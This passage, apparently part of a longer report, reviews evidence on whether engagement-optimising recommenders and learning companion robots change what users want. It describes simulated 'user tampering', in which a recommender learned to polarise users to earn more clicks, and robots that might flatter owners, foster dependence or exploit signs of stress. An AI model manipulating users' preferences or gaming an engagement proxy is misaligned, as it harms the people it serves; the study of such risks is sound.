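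These results conflict less than they seem to. Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested choices that involved no dilemma, while many of the psychological experiments make people give up something attractive. Money also has a clear value, whereas it is hard to say how much you would enjoy a holiday somewhere you have never been. The choice between exercise and jokes involves a trade-off and no money, so it seems more like the choice between holidays. But the man has tried both many times, so he has less need to guess what he likes.

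Researchers also dispute how long such changes last. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes an experiment in which people chose between faces and the researchers sometimes swapped their choice without telling them. Two weeks later, the ratings of faces from swapped and unswapped trials did not differ. The same paper cites a study by Sharot and colleagues in which changes caused by people's own choices seemed to last more than two years.

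People can also come to prefer things simply because they keep encountering them. Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe this "mere exposure" effect as robust across many domains. It gives a robot a second way to change tastes, because the man would only have to keep hearing the jokes, without choosing anything.

### Weeks with a machine

A proper test of the third step would need to place a robot that learns from its user in a home for several months, then check what the person wants after the robot is gone. None of the studies here does all of this, but two recent ones come closer than the laboratory experiments.

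*Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week home trial with 40 autistic children aged five to nine who had already used a commercial robot called Qrobot. The researchers randomly assigned each family either to keep the robot or to give it up. Children who kept it became less anxious, but those who gave it up improved more in their motivation to interact with people, their understanding of emotions, and their empathy towards family and other children.

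This result fits better with a robot that changed the children's behaviour by occupying them while it was there than with one that lastingly reduced their desire for human company. If that desire had lastingly fallen, taking the robot away shouldn't have helped so quickly. Parents may also have spent more time with their children once the robot had gone, and Meng and colleagues had no records of how families used their time. *Beyond Usability* (2026), which appears to describe the same trial, acknowledges that eight weeks is too short to capture long-term adaptation.

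The clearest sign that what people want can change comes from text chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model colder or warmer by adjusting its internal activity. The warm versions joked, talked about themselves and behaved as if they wanted a relationship.

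At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4. People's sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and faster with the warmer versions. Warm versions also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future, although the month of use did not discernibly improve their mental or social health. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "liking" and "wanting", which psychologists also see in addiction.

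Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect an ordinary reluctance to say goodbye. The researchers had also fixed how warm each model would be, so the models didn't learn from their users. The trial shows that a machine's manner can affect what people want over a month, but not that a learning system would discover a manner that does this. A robot's body could make the effect stronger, as one would expect from Franklin and Ashton's argument, or people might simply tire of the robot sooner.

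### When a new preference is a wrong

A robot's reward table could look the same whether a person learns to like exercise or learns to need entertainment, as the earlier example with swapped labels showed. Most people would still welcome the first change and worry about the second. Philosophers have suggested several explanations for this difference, but none easily accounts for both cases.

Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink, without the person noticing, to fit what is available. If the robot rarely offers exercise and the man stops wanting it, his new preference looks like the fox's. One sign of an adaptive preference would be that he wants exercise again as soon as it becomes easy to get. Learning to like exercise is different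 because it adds to what he enjoys without first taking anything away.

The main difficulty is that adjusting your wants to your circumstances is often sensible. A man with a worn-out hip who stops longing to run marathons is probably better off, and nobody has wronged him. It matters whether the limit was real or the robot created it, but that is a fact about the robot, and the man's state of mind could be the same in both cases.

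Another approach is to ask him later whether he is glad he changed. People who have learned to like exercise usually are, but someone who has learned to need entertainment may not be, particularly if he now enjoys the jokes less but misses them more when they stop, a state that Kirk and colleagues describe. Asking him this is therefore a more useful test than watching what he chooses.

If a robot changed a person's preferences thoroughly enough, the person would approve of the change. A training objective that uses a person's final preferences has the same problem. Self-herding, in which people infer what they like from what they have done before, makes this worse. After six months of a robot's jokes, a man can cite those months as proof that he likes them.

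A third test is whether the change came about through the man's own judgement or bypassed it. Showing him a chart of his improving balance gives him a reason he can check, while offering the choice only after a cheerful song exploits his mood. The people who followed Salomons and colleagues' robots were mostly using their judgement, since they treated the robots' answers as evidence and stopped following them when that evidence turned out to be bad. The children who named a plainly wrong line probably weren't using their own judgement.

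Judgement plays only a small part in how people acquire most tastes, including good ones. Hardly anyone reasons their way into enjoying olives, and people usually come to love exercise through repetition, company and feeling better afterwards. A strict version of this test would therefore rule out a robot that made balance exercises fun. A looser version would require only that people agree in advance, which would allow the exercise robot but rule out most entertainment robots unless their owners had asked to become more dependent on them.

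The tests work better together. The man could say at the start which habits he wants help with, later spend a few weeks without the robot, and then say whether he wants to keep the tastes he has acquired. The break would give him some distance from the robot's influence, though it can't bring back the person he was before. He could also lose a benefit during the break, since the children who kept their robot in Meng and colleagues' trial were the ones who became less anxious.

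## What engagement-optimising recommenders do to their users

Nobody has yet followed a learning robot for long enough to see whether it changes what its owner wants. Recommender systems have been learning from people's reactions for years, and on a vast scale, so they are the obvious place to look for evidence. Critics accuse them of three different things:

- They show people things that people don't value.
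- They change people's attitudes or habits.
- They learn to change people because changed people are easier to please.

The evidence gets weaker further down the list.

### How a feed ranks posts

In January 2026 X, formerly Twitter, released the code behind its main "For You" feed, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported. The accompanying description from X (2026) explains how the feed works:

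1. The software gathers candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others from a search across the whole platform for posts that match the user's history.
2. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.
3. A neural network reads what the user has recently liked, replied to and shared. For each post, it predicts the probability of 15 actions, such as liking, replying, watching the video, lingering, or blocking the author.
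4. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

   score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

The recommender gives positive weights to likes and reposts and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. It lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, then shows the highest-scoring posts.

The user's reactions then join the history that the network reads next time, and engineers can retrain the network on them.

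The weights strongly affect which posts rank highest. According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, the formula that Twitter published in 2023 valued a like at half a retweet and a reply at 27 retweets. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a retweet and a 0.2% chance of a reply would score 0.114 (0.5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.01 + 27 × 0.002). A post with chances of 3%, 0.5% and 1% would score 0.29, so it would rank higher even though far fewer people would like it. A reply counts the same whether it thanks the author or insults them.

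### The next click or the next month

X's formula adds up the predicted reactions to a single post. It gives no direct credit for making the user easier to please next month, so it is myopic like the mall robot's rule. Follows are a partial exception. The network also predicts whether the user will follow the post's author, and if that prediction has a positive weight, the formula rewards a lasting change in the user's habits, since the feed will draw on that author's posts from then on.

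A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on long-run use is also rewarded for later clicks, so it has a much more direct incentive to influence its users. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) reports that research systems of this kind have produced more engagement than simpler methods, and that large platforms such as Facebook have begun to adopt such systems.

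A feed that predicts only the next click could still end up changing its users, because companies also choose between versions of the feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, point out that platforms run trials to find the ranking that keeps people coming back. Those trials could favour versions that happen to change users in profitable ways, much as the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments favoured learners that happened to cooperate.

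### What people click on and what they say they want

Milli's team also carried out the best available test of whether engagement matches what people value. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten the algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

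This table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (SD):

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Reader wanted more tweets like it (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted more tweets like it (political tweets) | −0.18 |

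The audit found that Twitter's algorithm favoured hostile tweets and showed people much more anger than the chronological feed did. People slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets. Twitter's own trials had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so an engineer looking only at usage would have counted it as a success.

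Milli and colleagues then built an alternative feed from the ten tweets that each person said they wanted most. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore make a feed more pleasant and more one-sided. (The alternative feed could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, so a real platform might find more civil tweets from the other side.)

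The audit compared tweets at a single point in time, and X has since rebuilt its ranking system. Participants also had to consider every tweet carefully, which isn't how people usually read Twitter. But the audit controlled for whom they followed, so their choice of accounts is unlikely to explain the extra anger.

### Feeds and political attitudes

People can read a lot of angry posts without changing their minds. The largest experiments on this, run on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, mostly found no change in people's views.

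In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some users from the usual feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. But the switch had no significant effect on their political knowledge, views on issues, or affective polarisation, which is how much more coldly they felt towards the other party than towards their own.

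*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea that people become more extreme because they mostly hear from those who agree with them. The researchers showed people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, reducing these from about 54% of what they saw to 36%. Among 23,377 participants, they found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. People engaged with a larger share of the like-minded posts that remained.

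Two later experiments on X did find changes. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as partisan hostility and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. For a week, some people saw about 91% fewer flagged posts than a comparison group, and others saw 23% more.

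Afterwards, people who had seen fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate this with roughly three years of the long-term change in how people in the United States feel about the other party. The posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were reading, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants hadn't noticed any change to their feed.

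*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the platform's own ranking, whereas in the Piccardi experiment the researchers decided what to promote. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier's team paid 4,965 users to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Because the team knew which feed each person had used before, they could separate the effect of switching the algorithm on from that of switching it off.

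Switching on X's recommender made people use X more and moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. For example, the share with a negative view of Ukraine's president rose from 33% to 41%. Switching the recommender off had no significant effect on opinions. Neither change significantly affected affective polarisation or which party people supported.

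The results probably differ because some of the algorithm's effects lasted after people switched it off. People who switched it on started following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. If so, the Facebook and Instagram result is less reassuring, since most people in that experiment had used the algorithm for years before the researchers took it away, and its effects may have lasted. However, the people who started on X's chronological feed had chosen it, and they may react differently from other users.

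These results conflict less than the headlines about them do. The 0.12 SD shift on X is about the size of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, and it was in opinions about current events, which are easier to change than party loyalty. Some of the shift may have been in what people believed about the news. Gauthier and colleagues also note that a feed's political effects depend partly on its owner's preferences, so the shift can't be attributed to engagement alone.

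All four experiments could also miss any effect the algorithm has on users by changing what people post. The review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes how people who want attention repeat whatever the algorithm rewards. If that has made posts angrier across the whole platform, everyone in an experiment reads angrier posts, whichever feed they get.

### Whether feeds learn to change people

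In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm can get more clicks by changing what people like than by showing them what they already like: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He says that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithm learns to make people more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

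*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a 2021 forum discussion, opens with a post that accepts that a sophisticated enough system would change users' preferences but doubts that existing ones do. The post argues that changing people is hard and that any gain from it would probably be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already want to click on. Introducing someone to a new video channel might bring many later clicks, but the person may have had a taste for such videos all along.

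Another participant proposed asking whether training would still produce a feed full of extreme posts if those posts got just as many clicks but had no effect on anyone's views. If so, the feed may well be making people extreme, but that isn't why it shows them those posts. The participant guessed that training would still produce such a feed, because extreme posts get clicks straight away.

The reason a feed is radicalising its users affects what it does next, though not the harm it has already done. So one reply to the sceptics, that the reason makes no difference to users, is only partly right. A feed that radicalises people by accident will stop if milder posts start getting more clicks, whereas one that has learned to radicalise them may keep showing extreme posts that get fewer clicks now, because those posts lead to more clicks later.

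Russell's argument also requires forward planning, or an outer loop with the same effect, and an algorithm that only maximises the next click has neither.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that plans ahead. They define user tampering as a recommender influencing a user's opinions or preferences to increase its reward. They test for this in nearly the same way as the forum participant, by asking whether a trained recommender would have learned to make different choices in a world where its recommendations did not affect what users wanted.

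Their recommender made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. One user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. The researchers also assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side gradually raises a user's chance of clicking on their own side's posts, up to 75%. They based this loosely on evidence that exposure to opposing views can harden people's positions.

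Tampering would bring more clicks overall. Showing this user only left-wing posts would bring an average of 12 clicks (30 × 0.4). If eight right-wing posts were enough to reach the 75% ceiling, those eight would bring only 0.8 clicks, but the remaining 22 left-wing posts would bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3. Tampering would still bring more clicks if it took 16 right-wing posts. A myopic recommender would have no reason to start, because showing right-wing posts reduces clicks in the short term.

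The recommender learned this strategy by trial and error. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked, the next quarter showing them mostly right-wing posts, and the second half showing them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whom it couldn't polarise, it recommended centrist posts. It used the same strategy on users it hadn't been trained on.

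A much cruder recommender did about as well. It chose the first ten posts at random, then stuck with whichever source had the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept leading to tampering when a safer policy earned similar rewards. But the crude recommender would have shown each partisan user about three opposing posts by chance, so it probably got some of the benefit of polarising people without learning to do it.

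The simulation shows that a standard learning algorithm can find this strategy if it exists and is easy enough to find. It gives little evidence about whether real people can be polarised so profitably, because the researchers built that assumption into the simulation. They also used a simple form of Q-learning that is proven to find the best policy eventually. The neural-network versions that companies use have no such guarantee and might settle on a harmless policy.

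None of the experiments on real feeds tested for user tampering. They changed what people saw and measured the result, which can't show why training produced the original feed. A proper test would need the company's help, and even then it would be hard to train a second recommender for a world in which posts don't affect anyone. A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that Facebook has experimented with deep reinforcement learning for deciding when to send notifications, but it's unclear whether a myopic method would have learned the same behaviour.

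There is a little evidence against the idea that feeds make people hostile because hostile people click more. When Piccardi's team changed how much hostility people saw on X, there was no significant change in how often they visited, how long they spent there, or how often they liked or reposted. Flagged posts also got no more engagement than milder political ones. But the experiment lasted only a week, and a recommender serving millions of people could benefit from a difference far too small for this experiment to detect.

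### What the analogy can support

Anyone reasoning from recommenders to other learning systems can safely assume that engagement is an unreliable guide to what people value, particularly when anger holds their attention. It's also reasonable to expect that a system people use daily can shift some of their opinions and habits within weeks, though probably not by much. Both can be true even if the system doesn't plan ahead.

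The experiment on X also suggests that a trial of such a system should include people who haven't used it yet. Taking the system away from people who have used it for years may change nothing, even if it changed them a great deal when they started.

Russell's argument and the simulation are good reasons to check any system rewarded for long-run engagement for signs that it has learned to change its users for profit. But nobody has yet established that recommenders on social media have done this.

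## Where the comparison with recommenders holds and where it fails

A social media feed and a companion robot both learn from people's reactions. But the feed ranks other people's posts for millions of users at once, while the robot acts in one person's home. Some of these differences make feedback shaping less likely in a robot, and others make it more likely or more harmful.

### A robot built as a recommender

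Social robots may become recommenders themselves. Huang and colleagues argue that today's social robots have too shallow a model of what their users like, and propose building in recommender techniques for profiling users, ranking possible actions, and protecting privacy and fairness.

The main profiling method is collaborative filtering, which uses other people's reactions to fill the gaps in one person's record. The software gives each user u a short list of numbers, p_u, and each action a another list, q_a. It then adjusts the numbers until

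f ≈ p_u · q_a

where f is the feedback the user gave, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The numbers come without labels, but suppose the first stood for fun and the second for exertion. If the older man's list is (0.9, 0.2), a joke with the list (1, 0) has a predicted feedback of 0.9, and a balance exercise with the list (0.3, 1) has 0.47. The software then ranks the possible actions, and the robot tells the joke.

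This design maximises predicted reactions unless the designer puts a better signal into f. Huang and colleagues mention learning progress and task completion as possible signals, both of which would be better than smiles. But they also suggest ranking a robot's rules for waiting and interrupting so as to "sustain engagement".

Three proposed safeguards are federated learning, unlearning and inverse propensity scoring. In federated learning, each robot trains on its own data and sends only changes to the shared model, so recordings stay in the home. Unlearning removes the influence of data someone wants forgotten. Inverse propensity scoring corrects for records in which the robot offered some actions more often than others. It divides each record's weight by the probability that the robot would have offered that action. If the companion robot has chosen entertainment 90% of the time and exercise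 10%, each exercise session counts ten times and each entertainment session about 1.1 times.

These protections are useful, but none would reveal that the robot had changed what the man likes. If months of jokes have given him a taste for jokes, reweighting his recent reactions only measures the new taste more accurately. Huang and colleagues describe long-term preferences as stable interests, which leaves out the possibility that the robot is altering them. They do list harm to people's wellbeing among the questions for future research.

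### What carries over

Both kinds of system use a proxy for what matters, and replacing one proxy often introduces another. *MTRec* (2025) notes that someone who clicks on a video may not be satisfied after watching it, and proposes adding a term meant to capture satisfaction. When this term was added to a short-video recommender, average viewing time rose by about 7%. The paper presents this as evidence of better recommendations, but people can also spend longer watching things they don't value. The companion robot's maker would have the same difficulty using laughter as a proxy.

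Robots and recommenders also both learn from data they helped produce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation of a method developed for YouTube, in which an earlier policy had shown the least rewarding items too often. A learner trained on the resulting data without correcting for this missed the best item, while a corrected learner found it. But the correction works only if the earlier policy sometimes showed every option the new one might choose.

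A robot gets less informative feedback than a feed does. A feed usually shows several items, so a user's choice reveals which one they prefer. As Huang and colleagues note, a robot usually carries out only its top-ranked action and gets a reaction to that alone. If the companion robot stops offering exercises, no reweighting can show whether the man would enjoy them now. As a partial remedy, Huang and colleagues have the robot remember its whole ranking, so that a remark like "can you do cleaning first?" counts in favour of an option it didn't choose.

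Personalisation has almost the same effects in robots as in recommenders. It helps both suit a person, and also helps them find whatever gets a reaction from that person. ARIO, for example, settled on a different strategy for each reader it interrupted.

The comparison holds only partly for business models. A platform that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, whereas a company that sells a robot vacuum is paid before the robot is used. Subscriptions fall in between, as with ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot for older people. According to *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the hardware is free, but users pay a $250 initiation fee and at least $40 a month unless a public programme pays for them. The maker also promises never to sell their data.

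ElliQ subscribers pay the same whether they talk to the robot all day or only greet it at breakfast, so its maker gains nothing directly from extra minutes of use. But the maker does gain from keeping each subscriber, who is worth at least $480 a year, and people who would badly miss a robot are less likely to cancel. A subscription therefore weakens the maker's incentive to waste people's time, but leaves an incentive to make them dependent on the robot.

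### Twenty reactions a day

The strongest reason to worry less about robots is that one household produces very little data. Suppose the companion robot gets 20 reactions a day, or 7,300 a year. The real number could be higher, since Fortune (2023) reported an average of 33.6 interactions a day among ElliQ users in a New York programme. *UniFormer* (2026) describes a short-video platform that records more than 50 billion interactions a day from over 400 million daily users. At 20 reactions a day, the robot would need nearly seven million years to collect what the platform collects in a day.

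People may not react to videos much more often than to a robot. *VK-LSVD* (Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) released 40 billion interactions, collected over six months from 10 million users of another video service, or about 22 per user per day. The average on the larger platform is about 125. Most of the gap between the robot and the platforms therefore comes from the platforms pooling many people's reactions.

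What the robot can learn from its 7,300 reactions depends on how big the differences are. Suppose it compares two ways of behaving that each succeed about half the time, and tries them equally often. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d in their success rates, at the usual 5% significance threshold, it needs roughly

N = 8/d²

reactions in total. The following table shows how long that would take in one home:

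| Difference in success rate | Reactions needed | Time at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 200 | 10 days |
| 5 points | 3,200 | 5 months |
| 1 point | 80,000 | 11 years |
| 0.5 points | 320,000 | 44 years |

A learning rule can change the robot's behaviour before the evidence is statistically significant, but with much less data than this the robot will often favour the wrong option. The estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes that the man's tastes stay the same and that the robot has nothing else to learn.

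So the companion robot could learn within two weeks that jokes get a much better response than exercises. But it couldn't make the tiny improvements that platforms depend on. *UniFormer*'s developers consider a 0.05% relative gain in their main accuracy measure highly significant. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, YouTube's reinforcement-learning method changed watch time by less than 1% in live tests.

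Scarce data also makes it unlikely that a robot confined to one home will learn to deliberately change its owner, because it sees the owner change only once. But scarce data offers much less protection against the robot learning a crude trick that earns an immediate reward.

### Checks that a feed lacks

Many household jobs have a result that somebody can inspect. A robot vacuum's owner can check whether the floor is clean, but there is no similar check on whether an evening of videos was worth watching. Although automated judges can misread a robot's work, as the drawer experiment showed, an owner who wants a clean kitchen will eventually notice if it is dirty. Being able to inspect the result lowers the risk for chores but does little for conversation, where the person's reaction may be the only result.

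Owners can also deliberately correct a robot in plain words. Users of a feed can block an author or mute a topic, but most of what the feed learns comes from behaviour they didn't intend as instruction. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old ElliQ owner whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, sometimes tells the robot to leave him alone for a while, so his wishes don't have to be inferred from his behaviour. Such corrections lower the risk as long as the robot changes its habits before its owner tires of repeating them.

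### A body in the room

Robots are more worrying than feeds in one respect, because they have many more ways to get a reaction. A feed chooses among posts that other people have made, while a robot chooses its own words, timing, tone and distance. But a robot has no equivalent of the many people who compete for attention on a feed by posting whatever it rewards.

A robot that can move things can also change which choices are easy. The companion robot could put the exercise mat in a cupboard and leave the quiz cards on the table, and the man might start to choose quizzes because they were within reach. A feed can make a post harder to find, but it can't move objects around someone's home. Few companion robots can do so yet. ElliQ, for instance, is a swivelling head beside a touchscreen.

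Franklin and Ashton argue that physical presence itself makes robots more influential than recommenders, because people respond socially to a body. They rely heavily on two studies that compared robots with screens.

In *People respond better to robots than computer tablets delivering healthcare instructions* (Mann, MacDonald and colleagues, 2015), 65 people interacted with either a robot or a tablet, which asked about their health and took them through simple physical tests and a relaxation exercise. People spoke and smiled more with the robot, were more likely to do the relaxation exercise, trusted the robot more, and were keener to interact with it again. This is good evidence of influence during one session, but the study didn't follow people over time.

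Franklin and Ashton say that Kidd and Breazeal's *Robots at Home* (2008) replicated this result, but it came out seven years earlier and tested something different. Kidd and Breazeal gave 45 people who wanted to lose weight one of three ways to record their food and exercise for up to six weeks. A third got Autom, a small robot that talked to them and moved its head and eyes to look at them. Another third got a computer with the same software and touchscreen, and the rest got a paper log.

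| | Robot | Computer | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average days of use | 50.6 | 36.2 | 26.7 |
| Body weight lost | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

People kept using the robot for longer (some carried on after the six weeks) and felt much closer to it. On a scale from 0 (strong agreement with statements about trust and shared goals) to 600 (strong disagreement), robot users averaged 68 and computer users 234. But the robot users lost no more weight than the others. Kidd and Breazeal had predicted this, because they expected longer use to affect weight only over a much longer period. A robot rewarded for days of use would still have looked like a clear success at six weeks.

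The study can't show how much of the difference came from the robot's body. The computer didn't speak or have eyes, so a talking face on its screen might have worked as well as the robot. The published statistics also imply that the usage comparison covered only 33 of the 45 participants.

Later reviews disagree about how much a robot's physical presence matters. *The benefit of being physically present* surveyed 33 experiments and concluded that robots in the room were more persuasive and better liked than robots or characters on a screen. It counted the direction of each effect but did not pool effect sizes. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) pooled effect sizes from 34 studies that compared a physical robot with the same or a similar robot on a screen or in virtual reality. It found no significant difference in engagement, in how humanlike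 the robot seemed, or in how much it felt like a social presence.

*Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, which covers 30 studies and 1,944 people, found that physical presence had no significant effect on people's acceptance of robots, including trust, enjoyment and actual use. For engagement, the average correlation was −0.19 (95% confidence interval −0.41 to 0.04), so a moderate difference is still possible. The results varied widely between studies, and most participants were young. Esterwood and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues that did find an advantage for physical robots when researchers measured what people did rather than what they reported.

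These meta-analyses mostly compare a robot with a picture of a robot. If the picture influences people about as much, the influence may come from a talking character, whether or not it has a body. That would weaken the case that robots are more dangerous than chatbots, but not the case that they are more dangerous than a recommender feed, which has no character.

The gap between use and benefit appears in other studies too. *Using Robots at Home to Support Patients With Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* reports a pilot trial in which patients with a home robot took their inhalers more reliably and said they did more of their exercises, but didn't spend significantly fewer days in hospital. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a review of assistive devices, reports that a robot cat engaged people no more than a plush toy did. *Automated social presence in artificial agents* combined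 165 studies and found that the sense that an agent is a social being is strongly associated with engagement and loyalty, but less strongly with psychological wellbeing. The effects also weakened in long-term use, which is a reason not to assume that a robot influences people far more over a month than in an afternoon.

A body may also distort the feedback itself. *The effect of anime character's facial expressions and eye blinking* describes an experiment by Correia and colleagues in which people rated a selfish agent less harshly when it had a body. If this holds for home robots, owners would criticize a selfish robot less harshly than an equally selfish app.

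Robots can sense things about people that a feed can't. Huang and colleagues list heart rate, signs of stress and mood among the signals a social robot could use. Whether this raises the risk depends on what the robot is rewarded for. A robot trained to reduce discomfort could use signs of stress to notice that it was standing too close, but one trained to prolong conversations could use them to find when a lonely person was least likely to send it away.

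Finally, some robots serve people who can't easily leave. *Affective and Engagement Issues* describes therapy sessions for nine people with dementia, who rated the sessions with a robot 4.31 out of 5 and those without it 3.63. Eight of them complimented the robot, and one said "I begin to love this little guy". Their enjoyment matters, and a therapist was present. But someone with dementia may be unable to judge whether a robot is helping, or to stop using it.

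The person who decides to buy a robot is often not the person who uses it. In *Comparing Caregiver Perceptions of a Social Robot and Tablet*, 120 caregivers rated a robot as more useful than a tablet for delivering games to people with dementia (3.99 against 3.53 out of 5). They also thought the robot would do more to slow cognitive decline, although the ratings measured only their impressions. A robot that impresses such buyers can sell well without helping users, so the fact that people pay for robots offers users less protection.

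### Two ways to get the scale back

The argument from scarce data holds only if each robot learns alone. A fleet that pooled the reactions it received would have enough data long before it reached the size of a video platform. Lodewick (2022) reported that New York's Office for the Aging planned to give ElliQ robots to more than 800 older adults. If each robot received 20 reactions a day, 800 robots would collect 16,000 a day. Together they could detect a half-point difference in success rates in 20 days, which would take a single robot 44 years.

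Pooling matters even more for slow changes, because every household becomes a separate trial. Suppose half of the 800 robots tell mostly jokes in the first month and the other half don't. By the formula above, the maker could detect a difference of about 10 percentage points in the share of customers who still subscribe three months later. With 80,000 robots, it could detect a difference of one point.

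The privacy safeguards wouldn't prevent this. Federated learning keeps the man's recordings in his home, but it is designed to train a shared model on everyone's data. That model could learn that early jokes lead to loyal customers without the company seeing any recordings. Collaborative filtering also relies on pooling data across users, so a robot built to Huang and colleagues' design would do some of this pooling from the start.

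Most robots haven't yet closed the gap with recommenders, and Nguyen and colleagues report that most discard much of the experience they collect. A fleet would also have to compare results over months, because pooling immediate reactions would teach it only what pleases people in the moment. But the maker could make that longer comparison itself by keeping whichever version of the robot loses fewer customers.

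Language models offer another way around the shortage. Developers commonly train them on ratings from large numbers of people, so a robot that uses one to talk starts with a manner that many people have already liked. It can also be persuasive from the first day. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that the models can match people at persuasion, although results depended heavily on the setup.

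Training a robot's language model on ratings from many people prepares it for some kinds of feedback shaping more than for others. The raters usually judge short exchanges and don't live with the result, so the model learns what sounds helpful or agreeable but little about how to change someone over six months. It is therefore more likely to flatter the robot's owner than to plan to alter the owner's tastes, although constant flattery could alter them anyway.

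The two kinds of learning could also combine. A language model can already flatter, so a robot built on one would not have to discover flattery by trial and error. A small learning rule in the home would only have to choose among a few ready-made manners, such as brisk, warm or adoring. If the man responded well to the adoring manner 70% of the time and to the brisk one 50% of the time, the robot could learn this in about ten days, so the limit of 20 reactions a day offers little protection.

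### Cleaning robots, tutors and companions

The comparison with recommenders mostly fails for a cleaning robot. The owner usually pays once and can see whether the floor is clean, and the robot would gain little by influencing anyone's mood. Pooling data across a fleet would mainly teach the robots to clean better. The main exception would be a robot whose maker trained it on app ratings, because it could learn to ask for a rating on days when the house happened to be tidy.

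The comparison only partly fits a robot tutor, because a test can measure learning separately from enjoyment. *Exploring How People with Expressive Aphasia Interact* cites work by Leyzberg and colleagues in which people learned more from a physical robot tutor, so a body can help with learning. But enjoyment is easier to measure, and it can mislead. In *Robot-Supported Collaborative Learning (RSCL)*, students found an activity more interesting with a robot than with a tablet or a human instructor, but most of their other ratings did not differ significantly. A school that rewarded a robot for keeping pupils interested would have much the same problem as a video platform, but its pupils would be younger and unable to leave. The comparison would be much weaker if the school rewarded progress on tests that the robot neither set nor marked.

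The comparison fits companion robots best, though in some respects it understates the risk. These robots see the same person every day, their work often leaves no result to inspect, and their makers may depend on subscriptions. A companion that learns in one home, without a language model, will probably learn only obvious tricks, which its owner may recognize. One that talks through a language model could be charming from the first day, and one that shares what it learns with thousands of other robots could also learn what keeps people attached. It would then have as much data as a recommender, and it would also be able to speak and be physically present in the home.

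## Companion robots and talking toys on sale, and the rules that apply

Shops already sell companion robots and talking toys that adapt to their owners, or seem to. Three features can give that impression. A robot may remember details about its owner, such as his sister's name. It may have scripted attachment cues, which are preplanned displays of affection or sadness. Or its maker may train it on engagement, so that behavior that held people's attention becomes more common.

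Only training on engagement gives the robot a score to raise, though from the outside the other two can look much the same.

### What the products learn

Poketomo is a palm-sized robot meerkat from the Japanese electronics company Sharp, which chose its personality. According to Sharp (2025), it remembers conversations, places its owner has visited and things it has seen, and offers encouragement when the owner feels down.

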